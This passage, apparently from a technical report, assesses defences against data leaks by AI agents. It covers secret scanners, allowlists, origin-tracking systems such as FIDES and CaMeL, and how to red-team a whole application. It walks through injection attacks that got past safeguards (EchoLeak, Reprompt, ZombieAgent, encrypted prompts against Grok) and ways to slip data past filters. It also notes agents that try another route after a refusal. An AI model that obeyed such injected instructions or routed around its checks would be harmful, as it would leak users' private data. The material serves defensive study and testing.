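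Email and chat messages go through a service that the company already trusts, so a filter on network traffic can't distinguish a message to an auditor from one to an attacker, and a check has to examine the recipient. Shared documents are harder to monitor because the agent only writes to an approved service, and the data leaves later, when someone else opens the document. A file can also contain something that sends data by itself. The Hacker News mentions a flaw in Claude for Excel that let a hidden instruction produce spreadsheet formulas that do this.

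Every value an agent passes to a tool reaches whoever runs that tool. Even a search query gives the search company some information. In Deep Research, OpenAI applies its leak check to the agent's searches as well as to the pages it opens.

### Scanning for secrets and personal data

A pattern scanner compares outgoing text with known data formats, such as access keys with a fixed prefix, card numbers or phone numbers. It catches exact copies in the text it receives. It misses data in an unfamiliar encoding, data split over several requests, and private facts that have no format, such as the news that a company will miss its profit target. It also can't determine whether the recipient is entitled to the data, so it would raise the same alarm for a user who emails her own phone number to a colleague as for a thief.

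None of the product comparisons described earlier measured how well guardrails find secrets or personal data. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested two simple filters for secrets along with other defences. Its test agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to summarise web pages with sensitive data in its context. Instructions in the pages told the agent to send the data to an outside server. Without defences, requests reached that server in 88% of 480 runs. The researchers then tried each defence in 30 runs of the simplest attack.

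| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | 100% |
| **Warning in the system prompt** | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| **Markers around outside text** | 100% | 100% |
| **Warning and markers** | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| **List of allowed domains** | 100% | 0% |
| **Rules for suspicious addresses** | 83.3% | 0% |
| **Keyword filter** | 23.3% | 0% |
| **Entropy filter** | 0% | 0% |

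The allowlist result is the easiest to interpret. The agent tried to reach the attacker's server every time, and the allowlist blocked every attempt because the server wasn't on it. The test unfairly favored the rules for suspicious addresses, because they looked for certain words and the attack's addresses contained one of them.

The last two rows are weak evidence for the filters. Both filters act only when the tool runs, so they shouldn't change how often the agent tries to send data. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids suspicious values while the entropy filter is active, but they don't explain how the model would detect the filter. A difference in set-up or logging seems more likely. The entropy filter had nothing to block.

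There is also a mathematical reason to doubt it. Entropy measures how varied the characters of a value are. If pᵢ is the share of the i-th distinct character, the entropy in bits per character is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The filter blocks values whose Shannon entropy is above 4, because random keys usually score higher than ordinary words. A value of n characters can't score more than log₂ n, so the filter never flags one with 16 characters or fewer. The paper's example key has 20 characters and scores about 3.8, so it would pass too.

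In 120 runs on harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server, which Lan and colleagues report as a false positive rate of 0%. This confirms that the attack caused the leaks, but it doesn't measure the filters' false alarms, because the filters weren't judging harmless requests. The keyword filter would probably have raised many, since one of its keywords is "auth", which also occurs in any address containing the word "author".

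The researchers also had the agent send the data in four pieces. At least one request reached the server in 77% of those runs, compared with 99% when the data was sent whole. They conclude that splitting defeats simple filters, but they tested the filters only on unsplit data. The conclusion is plausible, since a filter that looks for a complete key won't find a quarter of one. Their figures for how much leaked also contain an error. By their definition, a leak within the first three requests must be at least as common as a leak in the first, but they report 15.8% for the first three and 26.3% for the first.

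In 95% of the successful attacks, the reply to the user contained nothing sensitive, so even a perfectly accurate filter on replies would have missed those leaks. This rate depends on the channel. These attacks sent the data out through a web request, so it did not need to appear in the reply. When data leaves through an image or link in the reply, the reply is the right place for a filter.

### Known secrets and canaries

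Scanning is much easier when the operator knows the exact secret, as was the case for the reply filter that leaked nothing in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. An operator can scan for the application's own passwords this way, but can't list every private fact in a mailbox.

A canary extends the idea to text the operator can't list. It is a made-up string planted in a document, a mailbox or the system prompt, and a filter checks outgoing data for it. The string has no legitimate use, so an exact copy in outgoing data is almost certainly a real leak. A canary catches an attack that copies all of the marked text, but it misses a summary or a single figure taken from the next paragraph. An attacker can also encode or split the canary, like any other secret. The earlier filter's success is only indirect evidence that canaries work, because that filter searched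 for the secret itself.

A decoy password can reveal a leak without a filter. If someone tries to log in with it, the operator learns that it has leaked, even through a channel that nobody was watching, but only after the data has gone.

### Checking destinations and amounts

A list of allowed destinations checks only where data would go, so it catches encoded, split or summarised data sent to any destination not on the list. It misses leaks through permitted destinations. Lan and colleagues give the examples of compromised sites and trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere. Data can also leak through a permitted document service if outsiders can read what the agent writes there.

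Shortening a list removes some of these gaps but blocks ordinary work. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that overly strict lists cause frequent warnings, which teach people to click through without thinking. OpenAI instead checks the complete address.

Limits on volume and frequency compare the amount of outgoing data, or the number of requests, with a ceiling or with normal use. They can stop an agent from copying a whole mailbox, but they are poor at protecting small secrets. A six-digit login code fits in three bytes, so a limit low enough to stop it would stop almost all other outgoing data.

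### EchoLeak and three checks in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's email and files to answer an employee's questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from outside the company could make Copilot leak what it had found. Microsoft rated the flaw, called EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The attack needed no click, but the employee had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email.

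*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public reports and describes three checks, each with a different gap. A classifier screened incoming text for injections but let the email through because it read like an ordinary request to the recipient. An output filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies but recognised only one of the notations for writing a link. The browser followed a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load images and other material. The policy blocked unknown servers but permitted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and the data left through that service.

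Only the first gap is a matter of recall, because the other two checks followed fixed rules, which didn't cover everything the browser could do. For the second gap, a filter that examined the rendered page would not have depended on how the model wrote its links and images. Closing the third gap required a shorter allowlist or a Teams service that refused to fetch unknown addresses.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers did not need to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of some answers.

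Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defences against the attack. They expect a strict content security policy to stop it, and they expect a scanner for personal data and suspicious addresses to fail. These ratings are reasoned opinion. The paper mentions "our tests" once, but Reddy and Gujral did not test the defences.

### Reprompt and the second request

Copilot Personal, the consumer version, checked outgoing web requests for sensitive data. *Reprompt* (2026) describes how researchers at Varonis, a security company, got data past this check. The attack began with a link to Microsoft's own site that used a normal feature to fill in and submit a prompt. One click gave Copilot the attacker's instructions as if the user had typed them.

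Copilot usually refused to open a URL without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from a URL before opening it. The researchers got past the refusal with misleading wording. The data removal apparently applied only to the first request. In one test, Copilot removed a made-up phrase from the first request but sent it with the second. Later instructions came from the attacker's server and depended on what Copilot had already sent, so checking the opening message couldn't reveal what data the attack would take.

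The later requests bypassed the scanner, so a more accurate one wouldn't have closed this gap. A tester who tried each leak only once would have missed the gap and recorded that the safeguard worked. Varonis advises vendors to apply their safeguards to repeated and follow-up actions too.

The researchers reported the flaw on August 31, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on January 13, 2026, according to BeyondMachines. Varonis confirms the fix without describing it. The flaw did not affect enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

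### OpenAI's successive link rules

In early 2023, the security researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red reported that ChatGPT could leak data through images without the user clicking anything. Bing Chat had the same flaw, which Microsoft closed that May with a content security policy. OpenAI did not start addressing it until December. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) reports that the chat window began calling a separate service to check whether an image was safe before displaying it.

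OpenAI didn't publish the criteria for "safe". Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that the researcher worked out some of them, found ways to bypass them, and discovered that the macOS and iOS apps lacked the check.

The later ShadowLeak attack sent data out through the agent rather than the chat window. OpenAI's Deep Research agent could read a user's Gmail and browse the web, and a crafted email made it search the inbox and send what it found to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a check on images in the user's browser could not catch it. OpenAI responded by restricting the addresses that ChatGPT could open.

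The new rule still let the agent add a single character to a web address. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes how ZombieAgent, a later demonstration by the security company Radware, used this to send data one character at a time. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening links from emails, with exceptions such as links in a well-known public index.

OpenAI published a broader version of this rule on January 28, 2026. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records addresses that exist on the public web. The agent may automatically load only addresses that exactly match one in that record. For any other address, the agent has to look for another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to load the address. An address that existed before the conversation is very unlikely to contain anything from it.

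The agent's choice among recorded addresses can still carry information. An attacker who owns n pages in the index could learn up to log₂ n bits from which one the agent opens. With 36 pages, that is about 5 bits per request, roughly enough for one letter or digit. A six-digit login code holds about 20 bits, so it would take four requests. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this weakness. The blog suggests that the agent never open the same address twice in a session, or that it reuse a stored copy. Either measure would make such leaks harder but wouldn't end them.

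Two exceptions to the rule depend on the user. Embrace The Red believes that ChatGPT also trusts addresses in the user's own messages. This would be risky in any product where a link can fill in the message, as in Reprompt. The warning works only if people read it, and few testers in Anthropic's approval study refused a clearly dangerous command. The Hacker News also describes attacks that forge the confirmation request, so the user approves something other than what the text suggests.

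Embrace The Red adds that OpenAI's developers may forget to use the check in a new product, as seems to have happened with the early apps. According to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Deploys Web Index Defense Against AI Agent Data Theft*, OpenAI also introduced a Lockdown Mode in February 2026 that disables high-risk functions of its agents.

### Encrypted instructions in Grok

In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI described a leak in Grok that text filters did not stop. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*, a user asked Grok to summarise a web page that contained encrypted instructions. Filters that scan text without running code had nothing suspicious to match. Grok decrypted the instructions with its own code tool and followed them.

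Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026) adds that the decrypted text wasn't checked again, because it entered the model's context as output from the model's own tool. Grok then opened an address that contained the current conversation and the user's name, approximate location and subscription level. About 40% of 20 attempts succeeded, though with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%. Most failures came from decryption mistakes, so they aren't evidence that the filters worked.

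A detector that scanned the output of every tool, including the agent's own code, could read the decrypted instructions but might still fail to flag them. An outgoing-address check like OpenAI's would not need to read the instructions.

According to РБК-Украина's *Grok может слить хакерам ваши чаты* (2026), Adversa AI also used this injection technique to make Google's Gemini break its safety rules, but couldn't steal data this way because Gemini's code tool has no direct access to outside websites.

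Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI, Grok's developer, on June 3, 2026. xAI confirmed the report but gave no date for a fix and didn't answer reminders in August. The attack still worked on August 19, and Xakep knew of no fix at the end of the month.

### Demonstrations and known attacks

EchoLeak, Reprompt, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and the Grok leak are all researchers' demonstrations, so they prove that the checks had gaps, but not that criminals exploited those gaps. For EchoLeak, Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's assurance that attackers did not access sensitive user data, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence of malicious use.

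Microsoft is best placed to know, since it runs the service and holds the logs, but outsiders can't verify the statement. A customer's records are weaker evidence because they may not show requests sent from the vendor's servers.

Chen and colleagues found that people plant injections on live websites, but their collection doesn't show whether any of these injections stole data. In the Grok Build case, badly designed links left real company data open to strangers, and no injection was involved.

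### Guarantees for one channel

A check can give a firm guarantee if it doesn't have to interpret text and everything in the channel must pass through it. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a leak in its assistant Amazon Q by no longer displaying clickable links, which meets both conditions for those links. A list of allowed destinations also meets them when software outside the model enforces it, but the guarantee doesn't cover what the listed sites do with a request. If one of them forwards requests, as the Teams service did, the operator has effectively allowed every destination that site can reach.

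OpenAI's index rule gives a narrower guarantee. It prevents automatic requests from carrying private data in a newly written address, but the choice of address can still reveal a few bits. Limiting the number of requests can cap this leak. If each request reveals at most b bits through the choice of page, c requests reveal at most b × c bits. Ten requests among 36 pages would reveal at most about 52 bits, which is too few for a long report but enough for a login code.

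Injection classifiers and pattern scanners can miss what they are meant to detect, and are more likely to when an attacker can choose the wording or encoding. Even an exact filter for a known password can miss it if the model rewrites the password before sending it. An alert from a canary is close to proof of a leak, but the lack of an alert is only weak evidence that no data has left.

A guarantee for one channel doesn't protect the others. An assistant that never loads an outside image can still send the same profit figure by email. A rule that allows email only to known contacts doesn't stop the assistant from sharing a document through a public link.

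## Can tracking the origin of data reveal leaks that scanning misses?

Information-flow tracking labels data by its source, so it doesn't have to recognise sensitive content. If an email contains the news that a company will miss its profit target, the tracker labels the email, passes the label on to anything the assistant derives from it, and checks the label before the data leaves. A pattern scanner can't recognise that news, and a list of allowed addresses doesn't show whether a colleague on the list may know it.

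### Labels and how they combine

A label usually has a secrecy part and a trust part. The simplest secrecy labels are "secret" and "public", but a list of permitted readers is more useful in an office. For the trust part, data is untrusted if an outsider could have written it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine labels by keeping the stricter value of each part. If the assistant makes z from x and y, then

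readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and z is trusted only if x and y both are.

Software outside the model checks these labels before each tool call. A flow rule lets data go only to people on that data's list of readers. An action rule allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it.

A user might ask the email assistant to summarise two messages about the budget, one from finance and one from the lawyers, and send the summary to Ben. The user and Ben may read both messages, but Carol may read only the one from finance and Dev only the one from the lawyers. Because the summary draws on both messages, only the user and Ben may read it. The flow rule therefore lets the assistant send it to Ben but not to Carol. The rule would also stop the assistant from sending the summary to an attacker's address, even if the summary contained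 no password, card number or sentence copied from the messages.

The flow rule alone wouldn't stop a hostile email from making the assistant send Ben something the user never asked for. The action rule would block the call, because untrusted text led to it. For tools that send data out, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) accepts a call that passes either rule. A user can then deliberately share a confidential file with someone new, but an injected instruction can send data only to people already allowed to read it.

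### Too many labels or too few

In a conventional program, software can follow a value from one variable to the next, but anything a language model writes may depend on any part of its context, which is all the text it has received so far. The safe rule is therefore to give the model's output the combined label of everything in the context. But once the assistant has read one outside email, this rule labels everything it writes as untrusted, and the action rule blocks every consequential call for the rest of the task.

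Costa and colleagues measured how this rule affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, bank and team-chat tasks. With GPT-4o and no attacks, an agent without checks completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four environments. With the whole context labelled and the rules enforced, the agent completed 42%.

The opposite approach keeps a label only where the labelled text reappears. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) tested such a monitor on agents that use skills, which are packaged workflows that developers share and reuse. The attacks called tools that the skill had no permission to use, moved sensitive data to an untrusted place, or combined harmless skills into a harmful sequence. The monitor intercepted every tool call, checked its permissions and looked for labelled strings.

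The monitor cut the share of attacks that reached their target sensitive tool from 100% to 23%. It blocked 87% of forbidden operations, but it tracked sensitive data correctly through intermediate tool outputs only 66.67% of the time. Badhe and Tiwari attribute the remaining attacks to paraphrasing. When an attacker had the model summarise the data before sending it, the strings no longer matched and the data lost its label.

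The explanation is plausible, but the published results combine all three kinds of attack, so they don't show how many of the successful attacks used a paraphrase. Badhe and Tiwari also don't report how many attacks they tested, and a score of exactly two-thirds could come from very few cases. Without a false positive rate for this test, an operator can't tell how much harmless work the monitor would have stopped.

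### Planning without reading the email

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps outside text away from the planning model. As Kolluri and colleagues describe it, the planning model writes its plan as code. Tool results go into variables, which the plan can pass to other tools by name without the planning model seeing their contents. If a task requires reading the text, a second, quarantined model reads it. That model has no tools, so an injection in an email can corrupt its answer but can't make it send anything.

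*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks where the data in each tool call came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python, because some Python features make a plan hard to analyse before it runs and prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

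A CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, which rules out a request such as "check my last three emails and, if one asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar".

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system at Microsoft, relaxes this restriction. It hides a tool result only if the result's label is stricter than that of the planner's context, so trusted fields stay visible. For the meeting request, the steps are:

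1. The assistant fetches the emails, and FIDES stores their untrusted text in variables.
2. The quarantined model answers whether any email asks for a meeting, and the software accepts only yes or no.
3. The planner reads that answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a new variable.
5. The planner passes the variable to the calendar tool.

An attacker who controls an email can change the yes-or-no answer, which gives them one bit of influence over the plan. The answer still counts as untrusted, so the operator has to decide that this influence is acceptable. The attacker can also change the meeting details. If the planner needs more than a short answer, it can open a variable and read the full text, but its context then becomes untrusted and the action rule applies.

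### What FIDES costs in failed tasks

The table shows Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo results with GPT-4o. The attack counts come from separate runs with a fixed style of injection, and the other columns give the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Bank | Team chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No checks** | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
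| **Whole context labelled** | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| **FIDES** | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than whole-context labelling, but 34 points fewer than the agent without checks. Some of the failures were intended, because many bank tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the labels don't distinguish this from an injection. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or made incorrect or unnecessary tool calls. A better model helps with these mistakes, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

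The zeros mean that no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's own check counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues removed them after inspecting the runs. Across all the agents, they removed cases in which the policy had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack only changed some text.

A fixed list of attacks weakens a test of origin tracking less than a test of a classifier, because rewording an email doesn't change its label. The labels are a bigger concern. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but an operator has to label fields without knowing where attacks will arrive.

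### Asking the user instead

When a call is blocked, the application can ask the user to approve it instead of ending the task. Kolluri and colleagues therefore argue that the fair comparison is with an agent that asks for approval before every consequential action. They built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and rules so that it can try to avoid calls that would break the rules. The table gives their AgentDojo results with o3-mini. Approvals are totals over all the tasks an agent completed, and PRUDENTIA's figure is calculated from the published ratio.

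| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks before every consequential action** | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| **Whole context labelled** | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| **FIDES** | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| **PRUDENTIA** | about 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, although PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

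This suggests that labels reduce approval requests, but only for operators who would otherwise require approval for every action. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already use classifiers to avoid most approval requests. Classifiers give no guarantee, but an operator choosing between the two methods would want to see results for both in the same table.

The comparison also assumes that users approve the right things. PRUDENTIA lets a user endorse a whole email, which then counts as trusted. An email with ten tasks then needs one approval instead of ten, but a user who overlooks a hostile instruction among them approves that too.

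Labels don't require any approvals when the agent doesn't need to read untrusted text. On WASP, a benchmark in which a browser agent comments or votes on posts, injections diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. With PRUDENTIA, no injections succeeded and no approvals were needed. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent with every model, probably because the hidden injections couldn't distract the planner.

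The number of turns on WASP hardly changed either. For FIDES, though, Costa and colleagues acknowledge that querying the quarantined model adds delay and uses more tokens, and that they hadn't optimised the system for speed.

### Working out the influence afterwards

Labels can also disappear between sessions. An assistant might save a note from an email on Monday and use it in a report on Thursday, when the record of its source is gone. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which stores the labels with the saved note. After the run, NeuroTaint examines the agent's log to find out whether outside text influenced a sensitive call.

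NeuroTaint first checks the contents of the call for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for strings shared with the outside text, then for similar meaning, both in the whole text and in smaller pieces. If nothing matches, a language model receives the agent's history with the outside text replaced by something neutral, and judges whether the agent would still have made the call. This can catch a hostile email that makes the assistant forward a different message, even though the forwarded text contains nothing from the hostile email. The model's judgment is a prediction, so it can be wrong.

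Other systems infer influence while the agent is running. One, by Siddiqui and colleagues, estimates which messages affected an answer and regenerates the answer from them alone, so the new answer needs only those messages' labels.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of them designed so that outside data would reach or influence a sensitive call. It caught 187 of the 200 flows (93.5%) and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200 scenarios (8%). Paraphrase was still the main difficulty, as 10 of the 13 misses were flows that only a comparison of meaning could reveal.

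FIDES, used as a detector on the same scenarios, caught 54% of the flows and flagged 53% of the scenarios without one, which is no better than flagging at random. It flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks, so part of this may be a set-up problem, but the two rates are still similar without those four, at about two-thirds each. Cai and colleagues explain that FIDES treats any path from an outside source to a sensitive call as evidence of a flow. This is reasonable for blocking calls safely but a poor way to determine whether a flow occurred.

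NeuroTaint's reported false positive rate may understate the true rate. The threshold for similar meaning was 0.60 in ordinary comparisons but 0.95 for what the paper calls "safe-control policies". If those policies applied to the scenarios without a flow, the higher threshold made false alarms less likely in the only cases where they could occur. Even with a false positive rate of 8%, only about 1% of alarms would be real if one run in 1,000 contained a flow. The rate might be lower in everyday traffic, though, because many of the test scenarios deliberately resembled real flows.

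In a second review of NeuroTaint's 203 flags, Claude Opus 4.6 discarded all 16 false alarms but also eight of the real flows. NeuroTaint's own audit took only 0.25 seconds per run on average, but it runs after the data has left. It can therefore help an operator investigate a leak but not prevent one.

### What a correct policy still lets through

FIDES can guarantee that secret data doesn't flow directly to a place the policy forbids, whatever the model writes. This holds only if the labels are right and every tool call passes through the check. Costa and colleagues suggest, for example, that an operator could mark a document as trusted once an injection classifier finds no injection in it, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier's accuracy.

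The guarantee doesn't cover what someone can infer from the agent's choices. If the assistant writes to a supplier only when a secret sales figure is below target, the supplier learns something about the figure from receiving an email, whatever it contains. To prevent this, the policy would have to block almost every outside call after the agent had read something secret.

The auditor's forged address from the earlier example is a harder case. It keeps its untrusted label, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the call. But the user would also have to confirm the auditor's real address if it came from an email. Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests used policies that didn't check a call's arguments, so the results don't show how many harmless tasks this rule would interrupt.

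Labels also don't protect the content of an answer. A hostile email can tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The assistant would then send Ben an empty message, and both the choice of tool and the recipient would satisfy the policy. Requiring trusted content would prevent this, but the assistant could then never send a summary of outside email.

Finally, an agent can send the right recipient too much data. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to email the payment date and amount of a transaction to an auditor. The file-reading tool returned the whole record, and the agent also sent the card number and security code. A policy that accepts any trusted action would allow this email, because the user requested it and no attacker was involved.

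Lin and colleagues call this data over-exposure. They define it as

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

where D_total is everything the agent retrieved, D_trans is what it sent, D_nec is what the task needed and D_int is what the user meant to share. The over-exposed data is whatever the agent retrieved and sent without either reason.

The testing tool AgentRaft maps which tools can pass data to which others, writes user requests that should trigger each chain of calls, and records what the agent sends. Several language models then vote on whether each item was necessary, guided by privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR. In a test environment based on 6,675 real tools, 57% of the possible chains exposed more data than necessary, and 65% of all transmitted data fields were unnecessary. AgentRaft found about 99% of these over-exposures within 150 requests, while a random search found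 less than 20% in 300.

These rates describe chains of tools that AgentRaft was designed to trigger, so they don't show how often over-exposure happens to real users. They also depend on the models' votes about what a task needs, which people could reasonably dispute. The card number is a clear case, though. An operator could label each field separately so that the date can pass without the card number, or have the file-reading tool return only the fields the user asked for.

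## How can a whole application be tested for bypass and data loss?

Most of the error rates so far are for individual checks, and the testing tools that developers supply often test checks individually too. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, for example, runs each guardrail on labeled texts and reports its precision and recall, and OpenAI recommends evaluating one stage at a time. This is a good way to find a weak detector, but the operator of an email assistant also needs to know whether private data can leak when the checks, model and tools work together.

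In *AI security testing*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, describes how to test a whole application. Testers send attacks to the application's interface rather than directly to the model, and keep the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and filters the same as in production.

### What must not happen, and where it could

The tester starts by writing down what the application must never do. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends turning a policy into a requirement and naming the attackers and assumptions it covers. For the email assistant, one requirement could be that text in an incoming email never causes mailbox contents to reach anyone the user didn't choose, even if the attacker knows the checks and can send 50 emails. Another could limit the share of harmless tasks that the checks interrupt.

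Setting a separate requirement for each harmful outcome keeps an average from hiding the worst one. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested whether attacks could make an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, carry out five malicious tasks. The tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rates differed widely between tasks, and even a low rate of file theft could be a serious problem.

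Next comes a list of every way in and out, with the check that covers it. For the email assistant it might begin like this:

| Way in or out | Check |
|---|---|
| **User's message** | Input guardrail |
| **Incoming email** | Injection detector |
| **Calendar invitation** | None |
| **Sending tool** | Action monitor, list of known contacts |
| **Links and images in the reply** | Address filter |
| **Shared document** | None |

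The tester can report the two rows without a check as findings before running any attack. The list may be incomplete, so the tester should also compare the checks' logs with an independent record of the agent's actions, as Toyoda and colleagues did.

### Harmless tasks before attacks

Harmless traffic should come from the application itself, in the form each detector receives. The tester can record mailbox searches, calendar entries and confirmation messages, then add harmless messages likely to trigger false alarms, such as a manager's instructions or a security newsletter. The tester uses part of this collection to set thresholds and keeps the rest unused until the final test. Emails from one thread should stay in the same part, because replies often quote earlier messages.

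A detector threshold chosen using one collection of text may not work as intended on another, as in the PromptShield tests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set several detectors to flag 1% of 805 general instructions, but the percentage flagged changed on other collections of harmless text.

OWASP recommends confirming that the controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked. For the email assistant, this means sending each check an item it must block, then running harmless tasks with and without the checks to compare how many the assistant completes.

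### Fixed attacks, then adaptive ones

Testing starts with fixed attacks because they take little effort to run and are easy to repeat. Each attack has to reach the assistant by the route a real one would take. For applications that search documents, OWASP recommends putting the attack in a document, letting the application store it as usual, and confirming that a search returns it before judging the model's response. If the assistant never retrieves a test email, the run provides no evidence about the detector, though a tester might mistake it for a successful defence.

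OWASP also recommends sending forbidden tool calls directly to the software that should reject them, without involving the model. If the rule against unknown recipients exists only in the system prompt, this test will show that no software enforces it.

The tester then lets attackers adapt within a budget fixed in advance. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute used a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks to develop new attacks, then tested them on the rest. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. They also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know an application in detail.

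Repeating an attack can raise its success rate, even if the attacker doesn't revise it. When CAISI tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The budget should therefore specify how many times each attack runs and how many times the attacker may revise it.

Successful attacks are worth keeping for later tests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models and found at least one successful attack on each. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. Attacks that worked on a weak model may therefore be a poor test of a stronger replacement.

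### Planted secrets and a receiver

To check whether an application leaks data, the tester fills a test mailbox with invented secrets and sets up a receiver outside the application, such as a web server and an email account that record everything sent to them. The test can then detect leaks without risking real data.

Each run needs its own secrets, so that the tester can trace any secret that reaches the receiver to one run and one source. Some secrets should be random strings, which are easy to recognise. Others should be ordinary-looking facts that can survive a summary, such as an invented profit figure. If a request reaches the receiver without a recognisable secret, a person should examine it.

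The tester also needs to test the receiver before the attacks start, by sending it a planted string by hand and checking that the string appears in the log. Otherwise, a broken receiver would make it look as if the defences had stopped every leak.

Besides a receiver at an unknown address, the tester needs an outsider's account on the services the application is permitted to reach, such as the one where the assistant can share documents. If the application has a list of permitted destinations, it will block the unknown address every time, and a test with only that receiver will leave the permitted services untested. The receivers should keep recording after a run ends, because someone may open a shared document days later.

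OWASP similarly advises testers to look for downstream effects, such as an unwanted tool call, because this usually works better than scanning the model's output. The choice of attacks also matters. CAISI added tasks in which the agent sends all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, because AgentDojo had not covered theft on that scale.

### Scoring each run by stage

For every run, the tester logs which checks fired, what the assistant tried to do and what reached the receivers. The results of 1,000 attacks might look like this (the numbers are invented):

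| Outcome | Runs | Share of attacks that got this far |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter caught it** | 800 | 80% |
| **Model refused or ignored it** | 150 | 75% |
| **Monitor stopped the action** | 30 | 60% |
| **Exit check stopped the data** | 12 | 60% |
| **Data leaked** | 8 | – |

The leak rate is 0.8%, which cannot be calculated from the filter's 80% recall alone. The last column measures each check only on attacks that got past the earlier ones. To learn how the later checks would perform if the filter failed, the tester can repeat the runs with the filter recording its verdicts but blocking nothing.

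These extra runs also show whether the filter catches the attacks that work. In the LLMail-Inject contest, where participants disguised their emails, the attacks that detectors missed succeeded less often than those they caught. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded about equally often whether two production detectors missed them (39% to 44%) or caught them (37% to 46%).

A block doesn't always end an attack. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes agents that tried another path after a refusal, such as writing a file through the command line when the file tool had refused. The tester should therefore let each run continue until the agent stops, and score it by the furthest stage the attack reached. In the same tests, models given identical context sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the tester should run each attack more than once.

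Test results need a separate row for cases that a check refers to a person. In Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), one judge model referred 47 of 560 dangerous actions for human review. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted these as caught or missed. Given Anthropic's approval study, an operator can't assume that the person reviewing such actions will catch them.

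### Checking the scores by hand

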